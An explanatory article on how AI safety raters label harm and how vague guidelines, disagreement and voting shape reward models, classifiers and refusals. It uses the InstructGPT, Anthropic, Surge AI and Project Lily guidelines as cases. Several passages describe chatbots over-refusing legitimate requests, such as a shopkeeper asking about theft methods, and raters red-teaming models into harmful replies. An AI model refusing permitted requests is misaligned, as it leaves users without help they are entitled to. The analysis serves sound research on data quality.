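# Ambiguous Harm-Labeling Guidelines and Inconsistent Safety Data

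## How do harm labels get made, and how do they reach a model?

Harm labeling is the part of AI training in which people judge whether a request or a chatbot's reply is harmful, and whether the chatbot should refuse. Developers use these judgments, or labels, to teach a language model which requests to refuse and to build the filters that run alongside it. The people who label, called raters, are mostly contractors whom an outside vendor recruits and manages. They work from a guideline, a set of written instructions with examples that the developer revises during the project. A harmlessness label records whether a response is safe, or whether it is safer than another. A refusal label records whether the model should refuse a request, or how good a refusal is.

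No guideline covers every request. When a guideline is vague or doesn't address a case, two careful raters can give the same item different labels, and the model then trains on both. Raters also label inconsistently when they are tired, or when they understand the guideline but hold different values, so inconsistency alone does not show that the guideline is at fault.

A borderline request illustrates the process. A user says they run a small shop and asks which popular shoplifting methods to look out for.

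### From the policy to the guideline

OpenAI (2025) publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave. The October 2025 version includes a worked example in which a user asks about shoplifting methods in order to deter theft. The model should list common methods without detailed instructions for carrying them out, and a flat refusal counts as a violation. If a user instead asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting, the model should refuse. OpenAI acknowledges that a thief could use the deterrence tips too, but treats that as misuse by a person, which it can punish through the user's account, and not as bad behavior by the model. Under another rule, when information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step detail that could raise the risk of harm, though how much detail is too much remains a matter of judgment.

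The shoplifting pair goes back to the first Model Spec. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it intended the document as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses human judgments of responses to train the model. Raters need more than the public text, though. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and notes that it leaves out some internal policy distinctions. The Spec contains few examples, most of them close to an important decision boundary.

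The current version of the Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, and calls for models to use judgment in situations their instructions do not address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) objected that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they teach little about the difficult cases. If that is right, whoever writes the raters' guideline has to settle more of those cases without help from the public document.

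Before raters can apply such principles, the developer has to turn them into categories. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a paper from OpenAI, divide the work between two policies. The content policy is a taxonomy that defines which requests count as unsafe. The behavior policy assigns a type of response to each category in that taxonomy. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help. A soft refusal is gentler and more specific: to a user in distress, the model acknowledges the person's emotional state and still declines to describe methods of self-harm. The remaining type is to comply. Part of their simplified example policy looks like this:

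| Content area | Kind of request | Response type |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal advice | Classification, news or other contextual depictions, historical summaries "etc." | Comply |
| Criminal advice | Advice or instruction for wrongdoing | Hard refusal |
| Self-harm | Neutral, discouraging or recovery content; fiction | Comply |
| Self-harm | Stated desire or intent; requests for instructions | Soft refusal |

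Neither of the criminal-advice rows mentions the shopkeeper. The user wants to know how people steal, which resembles a request for instruction in wrongdoing, but the purpose is to stop them, which might fit under the "etc." Mu and colleagues stress that their table is an illustration and covers few harms; a production policy would be longer. But in a policy of any length, once a rater has picked the category, the behavior policy determines the response, so a small doubt about the category leads to opposite instructions. Vagueness in the behavior policy usually does less harm. Two raters who both think the model should refuse may differ over how warm the apology should be, but the user gets a refusal either way.

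### What the rater sees and records

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes screenshots of the labeling interface used for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human rankings. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Each contractor saw the user's instruction beside one model output, gave the output an overall score from 1 to 7, and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, gave harmful advice, or expressed a moral judgment. After scoring the outputs one at a time, the contractor ranked them all from best to worst, with ties allowed.

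In an earlier version of the task, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. The shopkeeper's list has the same problem, because its harm depends on who reads it and labelers can't tell from the screen whether the user really owns a shop.

The rater must also keep track of the label target, which may be the request, the response, or the whole conversation. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and responses with safety labels. Language models acting as annotators disagreed about pairs with an unsafe prompt and a safe response, although the task was to label the response. Human raters can also confuse the two. If the chatbot tells the shopkeeper "I can't help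 with that", the reply is harmless whatever the question, but it is the wrong reply under OpenAI's policy. Raters can't record that mistake on a form that covers only whether the response is safe.

Three label formats are common. The simplest is safe/unsafe. Some projects collect finer judgments and then reduce them to these two classes. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated prompts on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful, and the researchers collapsed the ratings into two classes. They justified this by observing that annotators who disagreed mostly chose neighboring points. Even so, 27.5% of the prompts, which came from the public dataset WildGuardMix, ended up with a different binary label than they had before. Binary labels also give barely harmful prompts the same weight as blatantly harmful ones.

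A guideline that uses a 1-to-7 score has to define what earns each number. In a simplified rule from Mu and colleagues, a response to a request that the model should refuse gets a 7 if it consists of a short apology and a statement of inability. It loses a point for each bad quality, such as judgmental language, and drops to 1 if it contains disallowed content. What earns each score therefore depends on the category of the request. A rater who reads the shopkeeper's question as legitimate gives the list of methods a 7 and the refusal a low score. A rater who reads it as a request for criminal advice gives the refusal a 7 and the list a 1. The list then averages 4, though neither rater thinks it deserves a 4.

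The last format is a choice between two responses. Developers often derive these choices from scores or rankings instead of asking raters for each one. A ranking of four responses without ties yields six comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

### From the label to the refusal

Comparisons feed a reward model, a second language model that learns to give each response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same request, then

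P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero means an even chance, and a large positive gap means that almost every rater should prefer A.

Training runs this relation backwards, from choices to scores. Ouyang and colleagues adjust the reward model to minimize −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons. Suppose that a share p of raters chooses A, the others choose B, and the gap is g. The average loss on this pair is

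L(g) = −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln σ(−g)

and its derivative with respect to g is σ(g) − p. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero, so σ(g) = p. Writing this out gives 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) = p, hence exp(−g) = (1 − p)/p, and finally

g = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If half the raters choose A, the gap is 0. At 60% it is about 0.41, at 90% about 2.2, and at 99% about 4.6. If everyone chooses A, no finite gap minimizes the loss. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the final gap depends on when training stops. The result is exact only if the reward model can fit each pair separately. Real reward models generalize across similar requests, so a split among raters over shoplifting also affects the scores for related questions, such as those about lock-picking.

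If 60% of raters prefer the list of methods to the refusal, the reward model learns a gap of about 0.41 between their scores. It would learn the same gap whether all the raters read the guideline the same way and found the two replies nearly equal in quality, or 60% were certain that the policy permits the list and 40% were certain that it forbids it. The comparison data doesn't record raters' reasons, so the reward model learns a mild preference even when raters disagree about what a rule means.

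In the next step, the chatbot generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty, weighted by β, keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behavior. If training reached the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, it would multiply the chatbot's odds of answering rather than refusing by exp(g/β), where g is the gap between the two responses' reward scores. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so a gap of 0.41 would multiply the odds by more than 600 million. Actual runs stop well short of that point, but they still push the chatbot towards whichever answer the majority of raters chose, so a 60–40 split does not produce a chatbot that refuses 40% of the time. When raters are almost evenly split, a few changed labels can reverse the direction of the push.

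Ratings can also reach the chatbot more directly. Mu and colleagues had raters supply an ideal response to each safety prompt, either by copying one of the model's responses or by writing their own, and trained the chatbot to imitate these responses before reinforcement learning. If a rater puts the shopkeeper's question in the wrong category and supplies a refusal, the chatbot is trained to imitate that refusal.

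Developers usually use safe/unsafe labels to train a safety classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text is unsafe. The arithmetic resembles that of the reward model. If 40% of raters call the shopkeeper's request unsafe, the best-fitting output is 0.4. The request then gets through if the developer blocks everything above 0.5, but not if the cutoff is 0.3. Developers can also use classifiers to prepare training data. Mu and colleagues used one to gather and sort safety-related prompts, and human raters agreed with 85% of the automatic process's decisions to mark a prompt as one to answer. As OpenAI points out, the product around a chatbot includes monitoring and policy enforcement as well as the model. A user who meets a refusal therefore cannot tell which component produced it.

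### Agreement, gold labels and votes

Developers need some way to check labels before training on them, and the usual one is to have several raters judge the same items and count how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters the raters when one label is much more common than the other, because two people who marked nearly everything safe without reading it would agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, subtracts the agreement to expect by chance:

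κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 responses:

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: harmful** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Rater 1: safe** | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| **Total** | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 10 + 75 = 85 responses, or 85%. Rater 1 labels 20% of responses harmful and Rater 2 labels 15% harmful. If their choices were unrelated, both would say harmful on 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of responses and both would say safe on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%, so chance agreement is 71%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. The table shows that agreement is weak on the harmful label, since both raters chose it for only 10 of the 25 responses that at least one of them called harmful.

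Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters. If both raters had called half the responses harmful and still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.70. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and conducted ten interviews. They note that researchers have published 22 agreement measures, many of them mathematically equivalent, and have not settled on a threshold for a good score.

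The other common check compares raters with gold labels, which are reference answers that experts or the developer's own staff write for a subset of items. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors this way, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers on which texts were sensitive. If the policy doesn't cover shopkeepers, the gold label for the shopkeeper's question is one researcher's judgment, and a rater who fails the item may still have read the guideline carefully.

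Where no gold label exists, teams often take a majority vote and treat the result as the truth. Harvey and colleagues call this a "silver label". Voting works well when raters make independent mistakes. If each of five raters is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But voting makes errors more common when raters tend to misread a rule the same way. If each rater has a 60% chance of misreading an unclear rule, the majority is wrong about 68% of the time. Voting also discards the margin. If three of five raters chose the list over the refusal, the split would imply a reward gap of 0.41, but the reward model trains on the majority verdict as though all five had agreed.

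For the same reason, high agreement does not show that a label is correct. Harvey and colleagues separate reliability, whether a measurement repeats, from validity, whether it measures what it should. Raters can agree because they share a wrong assumption or resolve an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Suppose a vendor trains its whole team to treat any mention of a crime as a request for criminal advice. Every rater marks the shopkeeper's question for refusal, which contradicts the developer's policy. If they agree on everything else too, kappa is perfect. Most of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed calculated agreement and tried to raise it, partly because outsiders expect a high figure. Several believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but still had to give each one a single label because the next stage of the work required it.

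## What do real guidelines tell raters, and what do they leave open?

Developers seldom publish the guidelines their raters use. In 2022 OpenAI published part of its labeling instructions for InstructGPT, and Anthropic explained why it had given its raters almost no definition of harm. Several later guidelines became public only because someone leaked them or left them in an open file. They range from a one-line task to a document of more than 200 pages, and longer ones do not always leave raters less to decide.

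### InstructGPT: a definition and an order of priorities

Ouyang and colleagues reproduce two sets of instructions that OpenAI gave its contractors for the final evaluations of InstructGPT. One is an excerpt on judging outputs for customers' requests, and the other is the complete instructions for a separate test of toxic language. When contractors labeled the training data, they put helpfulness first, so the printed instructions don't show the priorities behind the training labels.

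For customers' requests, contractors checked whether each output was helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI defined a harmless output as one that does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, damage property or the environment, or harm institutions and resources that human wellbeing depends on. For example, a harmless output treats people with respect and does not denigrate groups, use abusive or threatening language, or promote violence. It also includes sexual or violent content only if the user asked for it, and does not give bad real-world advice or promote illegal activity.

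The definition is about effects, while the examples are mostly about wording, which a contractor can check on the screen. Applying the definition to the shopkeeper's question requires the same speculation that had led OpenAI to drop its "potentially harmful" question. A contractor who relies on the examples can pass the answer, because describing how people steal is not the same as promoting theft.

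OpenAI also told contractors how to weigh the three criteria. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness came before helpfulness. A more helpful output could still win if it met three conditions:

- it was much more helpful than the other output;
- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task did not seem to be in a "high stakes domain", such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

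If two outputs were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, contractors gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the people the task would affect most. If the task did not make this clear, they marked a tie. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that they ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Beyond that, contractors had to use their best judgment.

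The exception for helpful outputs matters most when one of the outputs is a refusal. A bare refusal harms nobody directly and contains nothing false, so if harmlessness always came first, raters would rank it above nearly any answer that carried even a slight risk. The exception prevents this if the contractor considers the risk slight and the domain ordinary. Ouyang and colleagues were still exploring how to train refusals, and they warned that a model might over-generalize and refuse innocuous instructions.

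In the toxicity test, contractors compared several continuations of a sentence that might itself be rude, sexual or violent. OpenAI defined toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable text". A score of 0 meant not at all toxic, and 2 meant unambiguously toxic. A score of 1 covered both slightly toxic text and text that some people might consider toxic, so a mildly rude remark and a deeply divisive one could get the same score.

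Contractors also scored continuity, meaning how plausibly the output continued the sentence. OpenAI introduced this as another 0-to-2 scale, but described the scores from 1 to 7, with 7 for an excellent continuation. In a later passage, a continuity score of 2 means the output is plausible, which fits the first scale, where 2 is the top score, but not the second, where it is near the bottom. Most likely, OpenAI changed the scale and updated only part of the sheet. Contractors had to notice the mismatch and ask, or pick a scale themselves.

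All 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made it clear what they were supposed to do. Yet Ouyang and colleagues mention amending instructions that were confusing or inconsistent. Both can be true, because two people can read a rule differently while each finds it perfectly clear, and neither will raise a question about it.

### Anthropic: raters decide what harm is

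In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, because they wanted to evaluate training techniques, not to prescribe what the words mean.

The raters, recruited on Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk, judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks. In the helpfulness task, a rater asked the model for assistance and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the harmlessness task, known as red teaming, the rater tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with a harmful goal, and picked the more harmful response. The conversation then continued from the response the rater picked.

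There are reasons to leave harm undefined. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize. A detailed definition would have replaced some of those intuitions with the researchers' own. They also hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful for the effort as a smaller dataset checked more intensively.

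However, roughly 20 raters produced about 80% of Bai and colleagues' data, an average of 4% each. The person who held a conversation also labeled it, so other raters could not outvote an unusual opinion about a response. If one of the 20 considered mild swearing seriously harmful, that opinion would have affected every relevant comparison that person labeled.

Anthropic screened raters by spot-checking their writing rather than their labels, because it conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge responses well. In a later comparison on about 320 examples, Anthropic's researchers and the raters agreed about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. Random guessing between two responses would produce 50% agreement. The examples came from a test set that combined the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, so the figure does not measure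 disagreement about harm alone.

Anthropic changed its approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). To train its main models, it used human labels for helpfulness and feedback from an AI model for harmlessness. It still used human harmlessness labels to train the comparison models.

### Surge AI: rules by paired example

A much longer guideline came to light in July 2025. According to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), the vendor Surge AI had left an 83-page Google Docs file titled "Updated Safety Guidance" open to anyone with the link. Surge recruits raters through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, and its clients include Google and OpenAI. The document covers medical advice, sexual content, violence, hate speech and other subjects.

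Surge began by telling raters that most of its changes allowed chatbots to do more than before. It warned that a rater who kept marking things as unsafe while personally finding them fine "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". The warning suggests that raters had been marking too much as unsafe, though Surge may have added it as a precaution.

Inc. describes several rules that Surge explained through contrasting examples:

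| The chatbot should refuse | The chatbot may answer |
|---|---|
| An essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda | A joke about gay people, if it does not insult them or put them at risk |
| A first-person question about breaking into an office building | The same question about how "people" do it, in general terms |
| Instructions for making a 3D gun | Information on how guns are manufactured and how types compare |

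Pairs like these are easy to remember, but the two examples in each differ in more than one way, so a rater with a new request must work out which difference decided the pair. The essay is hostile and states an opinion, while the joke is play and need not be hostile. In the pair about the office building, the wording changes from "I" to "people", and the permitted answer must also stay at a high level. Futurism, summarizing Inc.'s findings, reports that the chatbot should refuse the first-person question and may give a general explanation, but omits the change of wording, which makes the rule seem to contradict itself.

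Thomas le Bonniec, who researches digital labor at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that raters have a difficult job because they must tell genuine curiosity from dangerous intent. Surge's distinction between "I" and "people" partly spares them this judgment, since two raters will nearly always agree on which word a user typed. But a burglar can get the general answer by changing one word, and an innocent user who phrases the question carelessly gets a refusal. Limiting the permitted answer to generalities reduces what the burglar gains.

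Other rules have no contrasting case. Surge prohibited medical advice without exception and told raters that the right reply was a "punt disclaimer", a stock sentence referring the user to a healthcare professional. Claims that AI will take over the world did not count as dangerous content, and raters had to mark them "Unrelated to Safety".

Surge told Inc. that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". It was last updated on July 16, 2024, only a year before Inc.'s article, although an old text can receive a late revision. The document tells people how to mark content, which is consistent with either a working guideline or a research project that used raters. Neither Inc. nor Futurism connects it to a particular client's model, and Futurism relied on Inc., so its article is not independent confirmation. It remains unknown whether any commercial chatbot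 was trained on labels made under these rules. The text also doesn't show how raters behaved. Without the labels, we can't tell whether they enforced the total ban on medical advice every time or ignored it for headaches.

Inc. reports that Surge's competitor Scale AI had also exposed its documents earlier in 2025 and began restricting them after *Business Insider* wrote about them. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which sets out in more than 200 pages what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behavior. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called some of its contents "really nasty" but regretted the secrecy, because such documents are among the best available descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave.

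### Project Lily: a threshold for passing a task on

A more recent leak concerns ChatGPT. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes instruction guides, chat channels and a rating system that OpenAI uses with hundreds of contractors. A contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to be asking for, then rates and critiques a set of responses. One guide defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, helps accurately, and has a clear, natural and "appropriately warm" style. The contractors also train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

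Project Lily is mainly about quality, and it is separate from OpenAI's review of chats in which users seem to be planning to hurt others. It addresses safety by instructing contractors to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns" or personal information. Contractors therefore have to decide whether a conversation is concerning enough to escalate, and the word "potential" means they have to guess how it might be used later. With a low threshold, they escalate a great many ordinary conversations, but with a high one, they may rate a risky answer on its clarity and warmth instead of escalating it.

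The summary step helps show why raters disagree. If one Project Lily contractor writes that the user wants to protect a shop and another writes that the user wants to steal, OpenAI can see that they disagree about the user's intent before it checks whether they disagree about the policy.

Contractors may also know more about the user than InstructGPT's contractors did. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that reviewers cannot see usernames but can see a summary of the user's "memories", which sometimes shows how the person has used the chatbot and where they may live. A summary mentioning that the user runs a shop would largely settle the shoplifting question. Because reviewers see such background for only some users, the same request can reasonably get different labels.

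Because some guidance is given in the chat channels, the written guide may not contain all of it. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers also answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. If a supervisor there explains what counts as a safety concern, the explanation becomes part of the guideline for everyone who reads it, but it won't appear in a copy of the guide.

### Five kinds of gap

These documents have five kinds of gaps: undefined terms, missing edge cases, an unclear label target, conflicting rules with no ranking, and no guidance on the mix of examples to collect. They are worth distinguishing because an edit that fixes one may not fix another. For instance, a better definition of "illegal" won't help a rater decide what to do when two rules conflict.

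Surge's chatbot must not encourage harmful illegal behavior, but "illegal" is undefined and, as Futurism points out, vague because laws vary between countries. Growing cannabis at home is legal in some places and a crime in others, and a rater may not know where the user is or which country's law to apply. "Medical advice" is also unclear. If a user asks how much sleep adults need, one rater may see general knowledge and another a health question that requires the disclaimer. Because Surge's wording is absolute, a rater who decides that a question is medical has no discretion about the response, which makes the definition more important.

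A rule can leave a case undecided even when its wording is clear. Suppose a user who says they own an office asks, "How could someone break into my building?" Surge's paired example distinguishes a user who asks how to break in from one who asks how people do it. This question is about what other people might do, but it is also about a particular building, which the user might not own. One rater could treat it as a general question and allow an outline of common weaknesses, while another could treat it as a request for help with a specific break-in. Adding an example about owners would settle this case, but not a similar one about tenants who have lost their keys.

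When it is unclear what a label applies to, raters can't be sure what they are judging. Surge's rule on AI takeover refers to "claims" without specifying who makes them. If a user speculates about AI taking over the world, "Unrelated to Safety" is a sensible label. If the chatbot announces that it intends to take over, a careful rater might think the rule was never meant for this case. In Project Lily, the "task" that a contractor escalates includes the user's prompt, possibly a whole conversation, and several generated responses, so a contractor could escalate an alarming prompt even when all the responses handle it well.

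A guideline can specify in a few words which text to judge. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a harmlessness instruction for a language model acting as the judge. The instruction supplies the conversation as context and asks whether the response is harmful, with the word RESPONSE in capitals each time. It does not define harm, so the judge has to use its "overall judgement", with the help of questions about discrimination, dangerous or illegal acts, and careless advice on sensitive matters.

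Guidelines can also leave open which rule takes priority when two conflict. Anthropic's red-teaming task covered both toxic language and help with harmful goals, but raters had to decide by intuition whether a response that insults the user is worse than one that gives a few vague hints towards a crime. Surge combined an absolute ban on medical advice with a warning against marking things that seem fine as unsafe. A rater who thinks a tip about drinking water during a heat wave is obviously fine can follow either the ban or the warning. A specific ban would normally override a general remark in an introduction, but raters have to supply that principle themselves.

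InstructGPT's order of priorities shows that a ranking helps but can still contain smaller conflicts. Contractors considered which output they would rather receive from an assistant and, in some comparisons, which would do more harm to the people most affected. For a question about shoplifting, a contractor applying the first test takes the point of view of the person asking, and a thief would prefer the detailed answer. A contractor applying the second test considers the harm to the shop owner.

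Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels separately so that raters didn't have to choose between the two goals, but the labels still conflicted. A preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained mainly on one kind of label performed much worse than chance on the other, because it tended to favor the response that raters in the other task had rejected.

The last kind of gap concerns which examples a project collects. It matters most when raters write the prompts, because their choices decide which requests the model learns from. Bai and colleagues asked red-teamers to elicit harmful responses and generally discouraged repetition. They suspected that experienced raters had moved towards more esoteric conversations as a result. Bai and colleagues describe no quota for borderline requests, such as the shopkeeper's, or for innocent requests that merely sound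 dangerous. A rater who follows the instruction has little reason to write either, since a harmless exchange looks like a failed attempt.

Anthropic's totals were also uneven. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, but the next two added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness. Nearly all the harmlessness labels were therefore for responses from the project's earliest model, while the helpfulness labels also covered responses from later, better models. Bai and colleagues came to think that asking raters for the more harmful response had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have raters mainly pick the response that improves the conversation.

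OpenAI's early customers wrote most of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data. Contractors marked 6.9% of the prompts in the training portion as sensitive. That share largely reflects what those customers happened to type, and it may be too low to teach a model how to judge borderline cases.

### One joke, two labels

Imagine a user asks a chatbot for a joke about Germans being punctual. The chatbot replies, "My German neighbor is throwing me a surprise party. It starts at 7:42." The joke is mild, but it plays on a stereotype about a nationality.

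A rater working under Surge's guidance can justify labeling a joke about a protected group being punctual as safe. Surge permits jokes about protected groups if they do not insult the group or put it at risk. Calling a group punctual is usually a compliment, and the joke puts nobody in danger. Surge also warns raters against overthinking.

A second rater can read the same pages and choose the opposite label. Surge's example of acceptable humor is a joke about straight and gay French fries, which plays on a word and attributes nothing to gay people. The forbidden essay attributes one motive to all of them. The punctuality joke attributes one trait to all Germans, so it resembles the essay in the respect that seems to matter. A flattering trait is still a stereotype, so this rater can label the joke unsafe.

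The first reading is probably better, since it fits Surge's stated aim of allowing more. But a careful rater could still choose the second, because the fries example supports a narrower rule than the sentence that introduces it, and Surge does not explain which one raters should follow in cases that fall between the two.

The same two raters would not disagree to the same extent under every guideline. Suppose they compare the joke with a polite refusal:

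| Guideline and task | Rater who sees a harmless joke | Rater who sees a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Surge: safe or unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| InstructGPT: does it denigrate a protected class? | No | Yes |
| InstructGPT: which output ranks higher? | The joke | The joke, if the harm is slight |
| Anthropic: which response is more helpful? | The joke | Probably the joke |
| Anthropic: which response is more harmful? | Hardly any preference | The joke |
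| Project Lily | Rate the responses | Escalate the task |

OpenAI's ranking rule for InstructGPT keeps much of the disagreement out of the rankings. The second rater believes the joke does some harm, but can accept that it is much more helpful than a refusal, only slightly more harmful, and not in a high-stakes domain. Those are the three conditions for the exception, so both raters rank the joke first. They still answer the yes/no question about denigration differently, and if OpenAI used those answers to train a filter, the training data would contain their disagreement.

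Anthropic's harmlessness task would hide the disagreement in a worse way, by discarding one side's judgments. Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the rater expressed more than the weakest available preference. The rater who sees no harm in either response would probably choose the weakest setting, so that comparison would be dropped, while the rater who objects to the stereotype would express a clear preference that would be kept. Even if half the raters found the joke harmless, the remaining labels would all favor the refusal.

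## How much do raters disagree, and how much of that is the guideline's fault?

In public safety datasets, two raters disagree about whether an exchange is safe roughly 20% to 25% of the time. When they choose the less harmful of two responses, they disagree nearly 40% of the time. It is harder to measure how much of this disagreement the guideline causes. The most direct evidence is an experiment on hate speech, in which raters with detailed instructions disagreed about 75% less often than raters with only a short definition.

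### How often raters disagree

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected labels from more than 70 raters in two stages. A rater first checked a question and the chatbot's answer against 14 harm categories, and could call the pair safe only if it was "risk-neutral" in every one. Raters then ranked several answers to the same question, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. *Aegis2.0* (2025), another public dataset on AI safety, had 12 raters label whole dialogues, with at least three raters on each.

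Most projects collect three to five labels per item, too few to show how opinion divides on a hard case. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports many more. For DICES-350, one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States judged the same 350 conversations between a Google chatbot and users who were trying to provoke it. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 judgments of each conversation.

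Two other datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, are about general quality, not harm, but some of their requests lead to refusals. Earlier releases had merged the raters' votes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) published the individual votes and studied where they conflict.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Which of two responses to prefer, for helpfulness or harmlessness | Raw, researchers against raters | about 63% |
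| BeaverTails | Whether a question and answer are safe | Raw | 81.7% |
| BeaverTails | Which answer is more harmless | Raw | 60.9% |
| Aegis2.0 | Whether a dialogue is safe | Raw | about 74% |
| WildGuardMix | Whether a prompt is harmful | Raw, original labels against new ones | 72.5% |
| DICES-350 | Whether the chatbot's last reply is safe | Krippendorff's alpha | around 0.2 |
| MultiPref | Which of two responses is better overall | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.268 |
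| HelpSteer2 | How helpful each response is | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.389 |

The WildGuardMix figure comes from the relabeling in *Paved with True Intents*. The annotators used a four-point scale, so the figure reflects a change in method as well as a change in raters.

The last three rows correct for chance, so a score of 0.2 does not mean that raters agreed 20% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha resembles kappa but works with any number of raters:

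α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A rough conversion between raw agreement and chance-corrected scores makes the rows easier to compare. About 55% of the BeaverTails labels were "unsafe", so two people labeling at random in that proportion would agree 51% of the time. Raw agreement of 81.7% then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63. For a choice between two answers, chance agreement is 50%, so the 60.9% for harmlessness corresponds to a kappa of about 0.22 and Anthropic's 63% to 0.26. DICES raters gave about 61% safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure ratings, so an alpha of 0.2 means two of them agreed on a little under 60% of conversations. These conversions assume that each published percentage is the share of matching pairs of labels and that raters could not declare a tie.

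On this common scale, the BeaverTails raters agreed fairly well on whether an answer was unsafe and poorly on which of two answers was worse. A rule in the guideline partly explains this. Raters saw the safety labels from the first stage and had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. The rule settled the easy comparisons, so most of the disagreement must be about pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. Agreement on which answer was more helpful was almost the same, at 62.4%, so the low figure isn't specific to harm.

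DICES raters also made a safe/unsafe judgment, yet agreed about as poorly as people comparing two answers. The conversations were deliberately provocative, many were borderline, and the researchers deliberately recruited raters of different ages and ethnic backgrounds. The rating form probably contributed too, because a "yes" to any of its 16 questions about possible harms made the overall rating unsafe. Suppose a rater who sees nothing wrong with a reply still has a 2% chance of answering "yes" to each question, through a slip or an unusual reading. If these answers are independent, the chance that the overall rating is unsafe is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%.

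The level of agreement also depends on how it is measured. In *GRASP*, a study of disagreement between groups of raters, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) found much higher agreement on the same data with measures other than alpha. One of these is plurality size, the share of raters who chose the most popular label. If every conversation split the raters 65 to 35 in favor of safe, plurality size would be 65%, but alpha would be about 0, because the labels would not help anyone tell one conversation from another. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that alpha may overcorrect for the excess of safe labels, and they note that researchers disagree on how to interpret its values.

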